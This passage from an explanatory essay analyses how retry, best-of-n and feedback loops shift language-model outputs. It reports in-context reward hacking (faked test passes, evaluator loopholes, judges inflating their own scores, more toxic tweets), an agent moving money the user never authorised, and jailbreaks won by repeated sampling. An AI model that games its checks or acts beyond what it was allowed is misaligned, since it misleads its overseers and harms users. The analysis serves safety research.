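Finally, the experimenter replaces the model. Yao and colleagues came close to doing this when they gave GPT-3 the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, and GPT-3 solved slightly more of the household games than PaLM. Both models pursued whatever task the prompt set. If the objective stays the same when all the weights change, it can't depend on anything specific to the original weights, although both models needed the general ability to continue a record of purposeful action.

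These swaps can show that the outcome depends on a component, but not that the goal is located there. In a similar puzzle that Flint discusses, a person without a working liver would stop making money, but it would be absurd to conclude that the liver is pursuing wealth. Flint answers that a system doesn't, in general, divide into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, and that the question of which part is doing the optimising may have no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting".

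But some swaps are more informative than others. Removing a person's liver stops them from making money, whereas changing one sentence of an agent's prompt leaves a working system that works toward a different outcome. Flint calls the ability to be redirected in this way retargetability, and measures it by how small a change is enough. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because altering a few memory cells makes it move the vase to a different spot, but a ball rolling into a valley is not. An agent loop is unusually retargetable, since anyone who can edit a sentence or a test can redirect it.

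Redirecting a system by changing its prompt doesn't settle whether its weights contain goals of their own. An employee can follow a new instruction from an employer and still have personal goals. To find such goals in the weights, an experimenter has to look for behaviour that neither the prompt nor the success test explains.

### Measuring pursuit of a goal in the prompt

Everyday performance is a poor measure of goal pursuit, because a system can fail from lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as a fraction:

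$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

*R* is the score on a task and 𝔼 denotes its average. The first term is the model's actual score, "random" is the score from actions chosen at random, and "full" is the score the model would get if it used all its relevant abilities. Even a weak model can have a goal-directedness of 1 if it uses all its relevant abilities. Suppose that random choices give a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds 17.4 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

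The score at full ability is difficult to estimate. Everitt and colleagues did so by splitting each task into parts and testing the model on each part separately. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated 10,000 towers using the errors from that test to estimate the height the model should reach if it measured as carefully in the larger task.

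The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each setting. No model was fully goal-directed on the tower task, or on a combined task that also involved planning and building, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be due to chance. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each block once.

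The models did better at carrying out a plan. In another task, the environment replaced 20 percent of the actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. No model completed it perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built about as well as they did when they only had to build. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a general property of each model.

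Adding encouragement such as "really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions improved its results, and adding that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But encouragement closed only part of the gap. If the goal came entirely from the prompt, we would expect a stronger prompt to help more. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring patiently. If so, a low score could come from strongly pursuing a different goal.

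The method assumes that models use nearly all of their abilities in the small tests. A model that was equally careless in those tests and in the full task would receive a perfect score. The models were also all post-trained, so the results don't apply directly to a base model. Everitt and colleagues describe them as non-scaffolded, but the models ran in an agent loop, since the environment answered every action before the model chose the next. The loop had no outer check on the result. The team also tried reasoning models, which often wrote the environment's replies themselves and so lost track of the real results.

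### Looking inside an agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that the prompt doesn't explain and for signs of the goal inside the network. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a square grid with walls and had it move one step at a time toward a marked goal. The full map was always in the input, so a failure couldn't come from missing information. They compared each move with those an exact route-finding algorithm would allow.

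The agent's share of optimal moves fell from about 97 percent on 7-by-7 grids to 79 percent on 15-by-15 grids. It was 100 percent on grids with no inner walls and 67 percent in dense mazes. Rotating or reflecting a map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs. Most runs were almost faultless, but 75 percent of the moves that weren't optimal were toward the key. Random wrong moves would often be toward the key too, so 75 percent overstates the agent's bias toward it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the bias comes from training, where keys are associated with progress in games.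 If so, the model's weights contain a small goal that conflicts with the one in the prompt.

In another layout with two equally short routes, the agent took the one with a useless key 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 percent of those runs, against 76 percent on identical maps without a key. With about 100 pairs of runs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The researchers trained probes, small separate classifiers that predict facts from the network's internal values. One probe reconstructed the map from the values just before the model began its reasoning. It identified about 70 percent of cells correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. Another predicted the agent's next move with 41.5 percent accuracy before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Predictions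 of the next five moves were entirely correct in at most 7.3 percent of cases, which is well above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing but too low to show a complete plan.

The reconstructed maps may explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the map that the probe recovered. This supports the idea that some failures happen because the agent has an inaccurate picture of the grid, such as a slightly wrong location for the goal, and not because it pursues the goal weakly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the recovered maps predicted the agent's moves less well overall than the true maps did.

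A probe can also find information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore tested whether the agent's moves would change when they replaced internal values with those from a run in which the agent or goal was elsewhere. The moves changed only when the replacement covered all the network's layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing one layer at the positions that the probes had read did not change the moves. So the network holds a rough location for the goal, but the experiment did not show that the agent's choices depend on it. Holding the location is also compatible with pure prediction, since a model needs it to continue a record of someone walking to the goal.

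### Drift and incoherence

Runs in both experiments were short, rarely more than about 100 steps. A realistic office task involves more goals to keep track of. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, reconstructed one successful run as a tree of 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep, which the agent worked through with 42 tool calls. At every level the agent can complete the local step but lose sight of its purpose. In one of their illustrations, an agent reviewing software contracts converts every price to a monthly figure to compare them. The conversion hides that one annual contract renews automatically next week, the deadline the task is about.

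Goal drift is the gradual loss of an agent's original objective. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Arike and colleagues (2025) measured it by exposing agents to competing objectives or by giving them a temporary goal and then requiring them to return to the original one. The first design puts a rival instruction or incentive in the model's input. In the second, nothing needs to oppose the original goal, but the history fills up with steps that served the temporary one, and a predictor may continue that pattern. AutoGPT's repeated steps suggest that this tendency can be strong.

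Because agents can drift, a claim that one pursues a goal should specify a time span. An agent can recover from every disturbance over 20 steps and still be heading for a different target after 200. The scaffold can counteract this by keeping the objective outside the growing history. Huntley's loop begins every pass with the same prompt, and Claude Code's /goal command checks each turn against a condition that the working model can't rewrite. In such designs the model may wander within a pass while the target stays fixed, which is a good reason to say that the lasting part of the goal is in the scaffold.

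Wandering also raises the question at the centre of *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which is whether AI systems fail systematically, as if they were pursuing the wrong outcome, or incoherently, in ways that serve no outcome at all. Running the same task many times can separate the two. If *x* is the result of a run and *g* the intended result, the average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-g)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[x]-g)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

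An agent's error can be split into bias, the distance between the average result and the intended one, and variance, the scatter of the results around their own average. Suppose the intended result is 10. An agent that always produces 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. An agent that produces 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. The first agent behaves as though its goal were 12, but no single goal explains the second agent's results.

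Some failures in the two studies were systematic and others were erratic. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested consistently measured too little when measuring was part of a larger task, and the pull of the useless key is also systematic. But Arghal and colleagues found that the agent's moves became more scattered on larger and denser grids, and that its accuracy varied more from case to case when the goal was further away. Much of its failure on hard maps therefore seems to be a loss of control, with no rival target involved.

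If a loop's success test catches scattered errors, a later attempt has a fair chance of succeeding because these errors vary between attempts. A systematic error tends to recur in every attempt. If the test detects it, the loop may use up its 50 rounds without finishing, and if the test misses it, the loop accepts the first attempt that contains it.

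## How far into unlikely outcomes can a retry loop push a predictor?

When a loop rejects failed attempts and asks the model to try again, it changes how often each result appears without changing the model's weights. How large this change can be is mostly arithmetic, based on the number of attempts and whether the loop selects among complete attempts or among candidates for each step.

### Retrying until a test passes

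In the simplest loop, the scaffold sends the model the same input every time, tests each response and stops at the first one that passes. Nothing from a failed attempt carries over, so the attempts are independent. Let *p* be the pass rate, the probability that a single attempt passes, and let *b* be the probability that a single attempt produces one particular passing outcome. The loop returns that outcome on its third try, for example, if two attempts fail and the next one produces it, which has probability (1 − *p*)² × *b*. Adding up the chances over *n* tries gives

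$$P(\text{loop returns the outcome}) = b\,\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

This is never more than *nb*, and never more than *b*/*p* however long the loop runs.

With unlimited tries the result is exactly *b*/*p*. The loop then samples from the model's distribution with the failing responses removed and the rest scaled up by 1/*p*. Each passing outcome becomes five times as likely if one attempt in five passes, and a million times as likely if one in a million does. The proportions among passing outcomes don't change, so a model that writes a clumsy fix ten times as often as an elegant one will still do so under the loop if both pass.

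The same limit applies to attempts that do damage but fail the test. The loop makes 1/*p* attempts on average, so an action that occurs in a fraction *b* of attempts occurs on average *b*/*p* times per run. If one attempt in 100 passes and one in 100,000 deletes something important, the loop will delete something important about once every 1,000 runs.

The loop's output also depends on how often the model produces fakes, attempts that pass the test without doing the job. Suppose each attempt has a 0.001 probability of being a real solution and a 0.0001 probability of being a fake. The pass rate is then 0.0011, and about 9 percent of accepted results (0.0001/0.0011) are fakes. If the task has no real solution, or the model can't produce one, every accepted result is a fake.

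| Tries allowed | Loop returns an honest solution | Loop returns a fake | Loop returns a fake when no honest solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 60.7% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 63.2% |

When honest solutions exist, extra tries don't raise the share of fakes above 9 percent, because the loop usually finds an honest solution first. When none exist, the loop continues until it finds a fake or runs out of tries. The limit *nb* reaches 1 at 10,000 tries, so it no longer constrains the chance of a fake. The model is equally likely to produce a fake on any given try in both cases. Giving a loop an impossible task and many tries therefore amounts to searching for flaws in the test.

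### Quantilizers

The limit *b*/*p* has the same form as a safety guarantee that Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her idea. An AI that picks the highest-scoring action may pick something disastrous that its designers forgot to penalise, such as crashing the stock market to make money. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*.

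An action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and the others become impossible. If the hidden costs of actions are never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. That limit is 10 times when *q* is 0.1 and 100 times when *q* is 0.01.

A retry loop is a quantilizer whose *q* is the pass rate. The designer of a quantilizer can choose *q* in advance to keep the risk acceptable, but a retry loop's pass rate depends on the difficulty of the task, so the guarantee is weakest on the hardest tasks.

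Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any strategy that multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/*q*. *When to use quantilization*, an online essay, restates this result and examines when the safety guarantee fails. If actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as unlimited hidden harms, the base distribution may look acceptable on average only because the benefits cancel the harms. Choosing the top tenth by score could then keep the harms and discard the benefits, so only copying the base distribution without any selection is safe. The essay describes this situation as realistic for fully general, autonomous tasks, whose effects can spread a long way.

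*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another online essay, applies the idea to language models. It suggests prompting a model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, drawing 1/*q* descriptions and keeping the best. A single draw is about as capable and safe as an ordinary good person. With many draws, the best may describe the work of a biologist more brilliant than anyone alive, or of a deceptive AI impersonating one. The essay concludes that such a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

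A reply to the essay accepts this, but points out that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that were never anchored to human behaviour. It adds that the trade-off matters less than a flaw in the starting point, which is that the text the model learned from isn't safe. That is a fair criticism of applying the guarantee to any predictor of internet text. The limits cap how much more likely a loop can make a bad outcome, so they are reassuring only if the outcome was very rare to begin with.

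### Best-of-n

Many tasks are scored rather than marked pass or fail. The usual loop for them is best-of-*n*, which draws *n* outputs, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). An outcome with probability *b* on a single draw appears among *n* draws with probability at most *nb*, so best-of-*n* can make it at most *n* times as likely.

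The typical change is smaller than this maximum, and it's possible to calculate it exactly if no two outputs have the same score. Give each output a rank *u* between 0 and 1, the fraction of the model's outputs that score below it. For a single draw, every rank is equally likely, which is also the assumption that Khalaf and colleagues make about scores. The best of *n* draws has a rank below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Differentiating gives the factor by which the loop changes the probability of an output of rank *u*:

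$$\text{factor}(u) = n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

With 100 draws, the factor approaches 100 for the very best outputs and is practically zero for an average one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the outputs that the loop returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

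The divergence is 3.6 nats (natural-log units) at *n* = 100 and 8.2 nats at *n* = 10,000. A typical returned output is therefore about 37 times as likely under the loop as under the model alone at *n* = 100, and about 3,700 times as likely at *n* = 10,000.

A pass-or-fail test limits the divergence because all passing outputs tie. If one attempt in five passes, retrying until one does produces a divergence of ln 5, or 1.6 nats, and allowing more attempts never raises it. With a fine-grained score, the loop keeps moving toward rarer outputs as it draws more samples.

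Best-of-*n* is also slightly less efficient than a quantilizer with the same maximum factor. The best of ten draws has an average rank of 0.91, while a random choice from the top tenth has an average rank of 0.95. This agrees with Taylor's proof, though the difference is too small for most developers to notice.

More draws don't always help when the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that as the number of draws, *n*, grows, the average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once. In the case they call reward hacking, true quality rises and then falls while the score keeps climbing.

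A simple case shows how early the peak can come. Suppose that an output's true quality equals its rank, except that the top 1 percent of outputs by score are worthless because they exploit an error in the scoring. The average quality is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1} \times 0.99^{\,n+1}$$

It is 0.49 for one draw, peaks at 0.81 for nine or ten draws, and falls to 0.36 for 100. With 1,000 draws it is close to zero, because the loop almost always finds an output that exploits the error.

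### Selecting at every step

The limits are much weaker when a loop selects among candidates for each step of a run. Suppose that the scaffold asks for *k* candidate steps, keeps the one with the highest score, and does this *T* times in a row. Each choice can multiply the probability of a particular step by up to *k*, so the probability of a particular sequence of steps can grow by up to

$$\underbrace{k \times k \times \dots \times k}_{T\ \text{times}} = k^T$$

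Choosing the best of four candidates at each of 50 steps can multiply a sequence's probability by at most 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. This requires generating only 200 steps, the same amount of text as four complete runs, but choosing the best of four complete runs would multiply the probability by at most four.

For example, suppose that a coding model is equally likely to check its work or skip the check at each of 50 steps, and that the scaffold keeps the candidate that finishes fastest. Without selection, the model skips all 50 checks about once in 10¹⁵ runs. With four candidates per step, at least one skips the check with probability 15/16, so the chance of skipping all 50 is (15/16)⁵⁰, or 4 percent. With eight candidates per step, it is 82 percent. Reaching even 4 percent by retrying complete runs would take about 45 trillion runs. No single step would look unusual to a reviewer, since the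 model skips half of its checks anyway, but the model would practically never produce the whole run on its own.

The factor *k*ᵀ is an upper bound, and real loops fall far below it. To select well at each step, the scaffold needs a score that predicts how the run will end, for example predicting at step 3 the outcome at step 50. Finishing time is easy to score early, but whether a program will eventually work usually isn't. Selection also fails if none of the candidates go in the favoured direction, which can happen when the model rarely produces such steps.

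Quantilizers have the same problem. According to MIRI's summary, they behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer that multiplies the probability of bad actions by at most 10 in each round offers little protection after 20 rounds. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of decision problems with many steps. Its algorithm finds a suitable policy in a reasonable time but relies on the assumption that costs are independent. A mistake early in a programming project can raise the cost of everything after it, so an agent's work may not satisfy this assumption.

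### Feedback without selection

All of these limits are relative to the same model and scaffold run without selection. They don't bound how far a run can get from human writing or from what the model would do in a single call, because feedback from the environment can move it a long way from both even when the scaffold has no candidates to choose among.

In the price function example, the tests expect whole cents but the prompt doesn't mention them. Before the first test run, the model might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing an edit that multiplies by 100. With the test's error message in its input, that chance might be 90%. The message would then have made the edit 9,000 times as likely, and best-of-*n* would need at least 9,000 draws to do the same.

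The feedback made the model more useful in this case, but it may not in others. After 200 rounds, the input may contain dozens of half-finished edits, machine-generated error reports and abandoned plans, in a sequence unlike any document in the training text. Training never corrected the model's predictions for such an input, so its low loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about what it will do next. PaLM's repeated thoughts and AutoGPT's stalled runs are mild examples of what can go wrong.

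Feedback can also select among outputs even when nobody designed it to. Edits that compile stay in the files and become part of later inputs, while the agent replaces those that don't. Over a long run, this works somewhat like selecting at every step for edits that compile.

### Ten thousand tries

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested independent retries on real models by drawing up to 10,000 responses per problem. They measured coverage, the fraction of problems with at least one correct response.

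One of the models tested was Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million weights, tiny by the standards of the time. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematical word problems, its coverage rose from 0.27 percent with one response to 57 percent with 10,000. The coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose from 0.02 to 7.1 percent on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

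The Pythia result may partly reflect lucky guesses rather than rare abilities that the loop drew out of a weak predictor. On MATH, a response counted as correct if its final answer was right, whatever came before it, and many math problems have a small whole number as their answer. A model that guesses the right number only once in 2,000 tries on average has a 99 percent chance of hitting it at least once in 10,000 tries.

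Brown and colleagues did check for lucky answers, but with a different model and easier problems. They read 105 responses that had been marked correct, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct for school-level problems from the GSM8K collection. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is post-trained and has 50 times as many weights as Pythia-160M. The reasoning was sound in 96 responses and faulty in six, and the other three answered a problem whose official answer was wrong. Even on problems the model rarely solved, the reasoning was sound in 11 of the 12 responses that had a valid official answer. This is good evidence about Llama on school mathematics, but almost no evidence about Pythia-160M on harder problems.

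The programming results suggest that guessing explains much of Pythia's success on MATH. A program must produce the right output for a set of test cases, so guessing a number doesn't help. None of the eight Pythia models, including one with 12 billion weights, solved any of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. That may be true, but it wouldn't explain the MATH result. Only reading the responses would show how much of the 57 percent reflects mathematical ability, but it would be a mistake to treat the figure as a measure of what the model can do.

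The zero on CodeContests also shows where retrying stops being practical. In theory, a model that gives every text some probability will eventually write every correct program. With 10,000 tries and no success, the success rate on a problem is probably below 3 in 10,000, and it could be many orders of magnitude lower. If it is one in a trillion, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries is about one in 100 million.

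Retrying was more useful with a capable model and a proper test. Brown and colleagues ran the post-trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, in a scaffold that let it search and edit code. A single run solved 15.9 percent of the problems. With 250 runs per problem, at least one run succeeded on 56 percent of the problems, while the best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. The unit tests used to judge the runs gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3 percent of the problems, but removing those problems made little difference to the findings.

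Without a reliable test, more tries soon stop helping. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 percent of MATH problems in 100 tries, and to 98.44 percent in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose a final answer without knowing the correct one: the most common answer, the answer that a reward model (a separate model trained to score responses) rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

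The majority vote fails because a correct answer that appears in 1 percent of responses loses to a mistake that appears in 20 percent, and a larger sample only makes that result more certain. Voting pushes a system toward the predictor's most typical answer and away from rare ones. A loop can find only those rare outcomes that its success test can recognise.

### Why coverage follows a power law

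Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose smoothly over several orders of magnitude. If *c* is the coverage after *k* tries, the negative logarithm of *c* shrinks roughly as a power of *k*, with constants *a* and *β* that depend on the model and the set of problems:

$$-\ln c \approx a\,k^{-\beta}$$

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), this pattern is a puzzle, because independent retries shouldn't produce it. For a single problem with success rate *s*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

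$$1-(1-s)^k$$

The chance of failure therefore falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this for individual problems in the Pythia data.

The power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. If a third of the problems in a test have a success rate of 0.1, a third 0.001 and a third 0.00001, coverage is 3 percent after one try, 22 percent after 10, 37 percent after 100, 55 percent after 1,000 and 70 percent after 10,000. As the number of tries grows, the model solves most of the easiest group first, then most of the next. A continuous range of difficulties makes the curve smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law for large *k* only if the number of problems with success rates close to zero itself follows a power law.

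So each tenfold increase in the budget reaches more problems that the model could already solve, but very rarely. The smooth curve doesn't mean that the model gets better at a problem by retrying, or that it learns anything during the run.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Hughes and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly tried to get post-trained models to comply with 159 harmful requests, making slight changes to the text, images or audio. The success rate rose with the number of tries in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers' refusal training had made compliance rare but not impossible, so repeated sampling could still produce it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually complied with every request within the allowed number of tries. Its success rate rose faster than a power law because no very hard requests were left to slow the rise.

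The hardest problems also consume most of the budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) studies the policy of retrying one problem until it passes before moving to the next. It models the failure rate after *k* tries as *k* to the power −α and reports that α is usually below 1. The average number of tries needed to solve a random problem is then infinite, because a few nearly impossible problems dominate the average. The number of problems solved grows only as the budget to the power α, so with α = 0.5 a fourfold budget solves only twice as many problems.

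Their remedy is to try each problem once, put the failures at the back of the queue and repeat. They prove that this solves at least as many problems for any budget as any other way of dividing up independent attempts, and that it keeps its advantage when the test makes moderate errors. Retrying each problem until it passes uses most of the tries on problems where honest solutions are rarest, and a pass on those problems is the most likely to be a fake. Moving on after each failure postpones those problems until the budget has gone to the easier ones, though it doesn't remove them.

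### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Independent retries use no information from earlier failed attempts. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, keep their better attempts and put them into later prompts. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes both systems and reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 mathematical problems.

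Both systems search for programs. Take the problem of finding a network of 50 points with as many connections as possible but no loops of three or four connections. A traditional search starts with a random network, adds or removes connections one at a time, and keeps the changes that improve the score. FunSearch starts with a simple program that generates a network, and then repeats three steps:

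1. It gives the language model some of the better programs found so far and asks for a variation.
2. An evaluator, an ordinary program that a person has written, runs the new program and scores the network that it produces.
3. The system adds high-scoring programs to the pool from which it draws later prompts.

Searching among programs is useful because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while most mediocre ones don't. A model trained on human code also tends to write short, orderly programs, which steers the search toward orderly objects.

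AlphaEvolve follows the same plan on a larger scale. FunSearch changes a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change an entire file of hundreds of lines in any language. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples and does better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch needed millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones.

On most of the 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good object instead of programs that construct one directly. The evaluator gives each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to the language model can thus start a fast search through millions of candidates. The model may be extremely unlikely to output the final object directly, even though the program that found it is fairly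 ordinary code.

Repeated selection explains why thousands of samples can be enough. Drawing 1,000 programs at once and keeping the best multiplies any program's probability by at most 1,000. Drawing 100 in each of ten rounds, with each round built on the best of the previous one, uses the same number of samples but raises that limit to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. The real gain depends on how well an early score predicts a later one. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for cylinders that all touch one another, they found that a score based on the distances between them led to faster progress than a count of touching pairs would have, because the count stays the same when two cylinders get closer without touching.

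AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Mathematicians want the smallest such set in a finite space whose coordinates are the remainders after division by a prime number *p*. In three dimensions, when *p* leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

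$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. The best earlier result had the same two leading terms and a less precise remainder, so the improvement is real but small. Two other Google DeepMind systems then proved that the construction works and verified the proof formally. FunSearch had earlier found new solutions to another well-known problem, the cap set problem, as well as better methods for packing items into bins.

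An experiment with Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, separates the effect of selection from that of the prompt. In two dimensions, over a number system with *q* elements where *q* is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that leave out about *q* log *q* points of the plane. The researchers then repeated the experiment, adding to the prompt only that a set leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets of this better kind and eventually matched the known result. If *q* is about 10,000, the better sets leave out roughly a million points and the earlier ones roughly a hundred thousand, ignoring constant factors. Both runs used the same evaluator, so the added information produced an improvement that selection alone had not.

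AlphaEvolve's success is hard to credit to the loop alone. Georgiev and colleagues report that expert advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results, and that the system did much better for users who knew the subject. Its language models were also post-trained, so its results don't show how far selection could take a base model. On one fairly easy problem, though, the researchers beat the published bound for a few dollars by running the cheapest model many times.

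Georgiev and colleagues judged in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was best at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found, because searching for the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too long. They didn't recommend it for problems that require a new and deep insight. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic of selection. A loop can reach an improbable combination through many moderately probable steps if each step raises the score, but it gets little help where no partial progress is visible. The same process also finds flaws in an evaluator, and some of AlphaEvolve's high scores came from loopholes that the researchers then had to close.

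## What happens when the loop's success test differs from what the user wants?

AlphaEvolve exploited gaps between a mathematical requirement and the program that checked it. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative. A computer can't test every point, so the evaluator might test only the multiples of 0.001. The function −sin²(1000π*x*) is zero at all of those points, so it passes, even though it is negative everywhere else. Georgiev and colleagues report exploits of this general kind, and others in setups that relied on answers from a cheap, unreliable language model.

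*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to rank singularities, which are points where a geometric shape isn't smooth. It notes that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever its evaluator measures, so what a result means depends on the test cases, the penalties and the stopping rule. An apparently perfect score could come from weak tests or a defect in the scoring.

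AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured score at the expense of what the user wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where training shifts a model's weights toward whatever earns reward, including unwanted behaviour. In-context reward hacking is the same failure during use, when the weights stay fixed.

### Optimising a score during use

A model needs very little feedback to start improving a score. In *Reward Is Enough* by Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), the scaffold added each response and a numerical score for it to the next prompt. The responses improved as this record grew, even when the same model supplied the scores. Whether this helps the user depends on what the scores measure.

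In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described two ways this mismatch can cause harm. In the first, the model refines its outputs. For example, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement from a simulated audience, and the tweets also became more toxic.

In the second route, the model refines its approach after an error. *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025) gives error messages from software interfaces as the typical trigger. For example, if an agent tries to pay a bill and the payment fails because the account is short of money, the agent might move money from a savings account that the user never mentioned. The success test is whether the error goes away, so no score is involved.

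Gallego also describes experiments by McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) in which models that reflected on earlier attempts found complex exploits they would never find in a single attempt.

### A model that grades its own essays

More toxic tweets may still be more engaging, so the tweet experiment doesn't show that the score failed to measure engagement. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in the score itself. They gave a model judge and human readers the same rubric and checked whether their ratings diverged.

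The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model judged each essay, rating it from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The loop ran for five rewrites. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in four settings that varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the writer each received. Three people then rated every version, and nobody rated two versions from the same run.

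The judge and the human readers scored the original essays similarly. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off after one rewrite or declined.

GPT-3.5 also rated each essay without the conversation that led to it. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so whether the same weights inflated the scores depended on the context. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when both roles received the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When the roles received different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant.

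The researchers suggest that the two copies have the same blind spots and that their shared history leads them to misread the rubric in the same way. The fresh judge's accuracy implies shared weights alone aren't enough to cause the problem. Claude Code's /goal evaluator also receives the conversation so far, but it is usually a different model, and the study didn't test that case.

GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its judge still gave inflated scores, but human ratings rose in the later rounds. The researchers suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, though two models that differ in many ways aren't enough to establish a trend.

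### When more draws make the result worse

Best-of-*n* can also go wrong without any feedback. Khalaf and colleagues call the number of draws beyond which true quality falls the hacking threshold.

The earlier example, in which the top 1 percent of outputs by score were worthless, had its threshold at nine or ten draws. If the worthless fraction is *ε*, the average quality is

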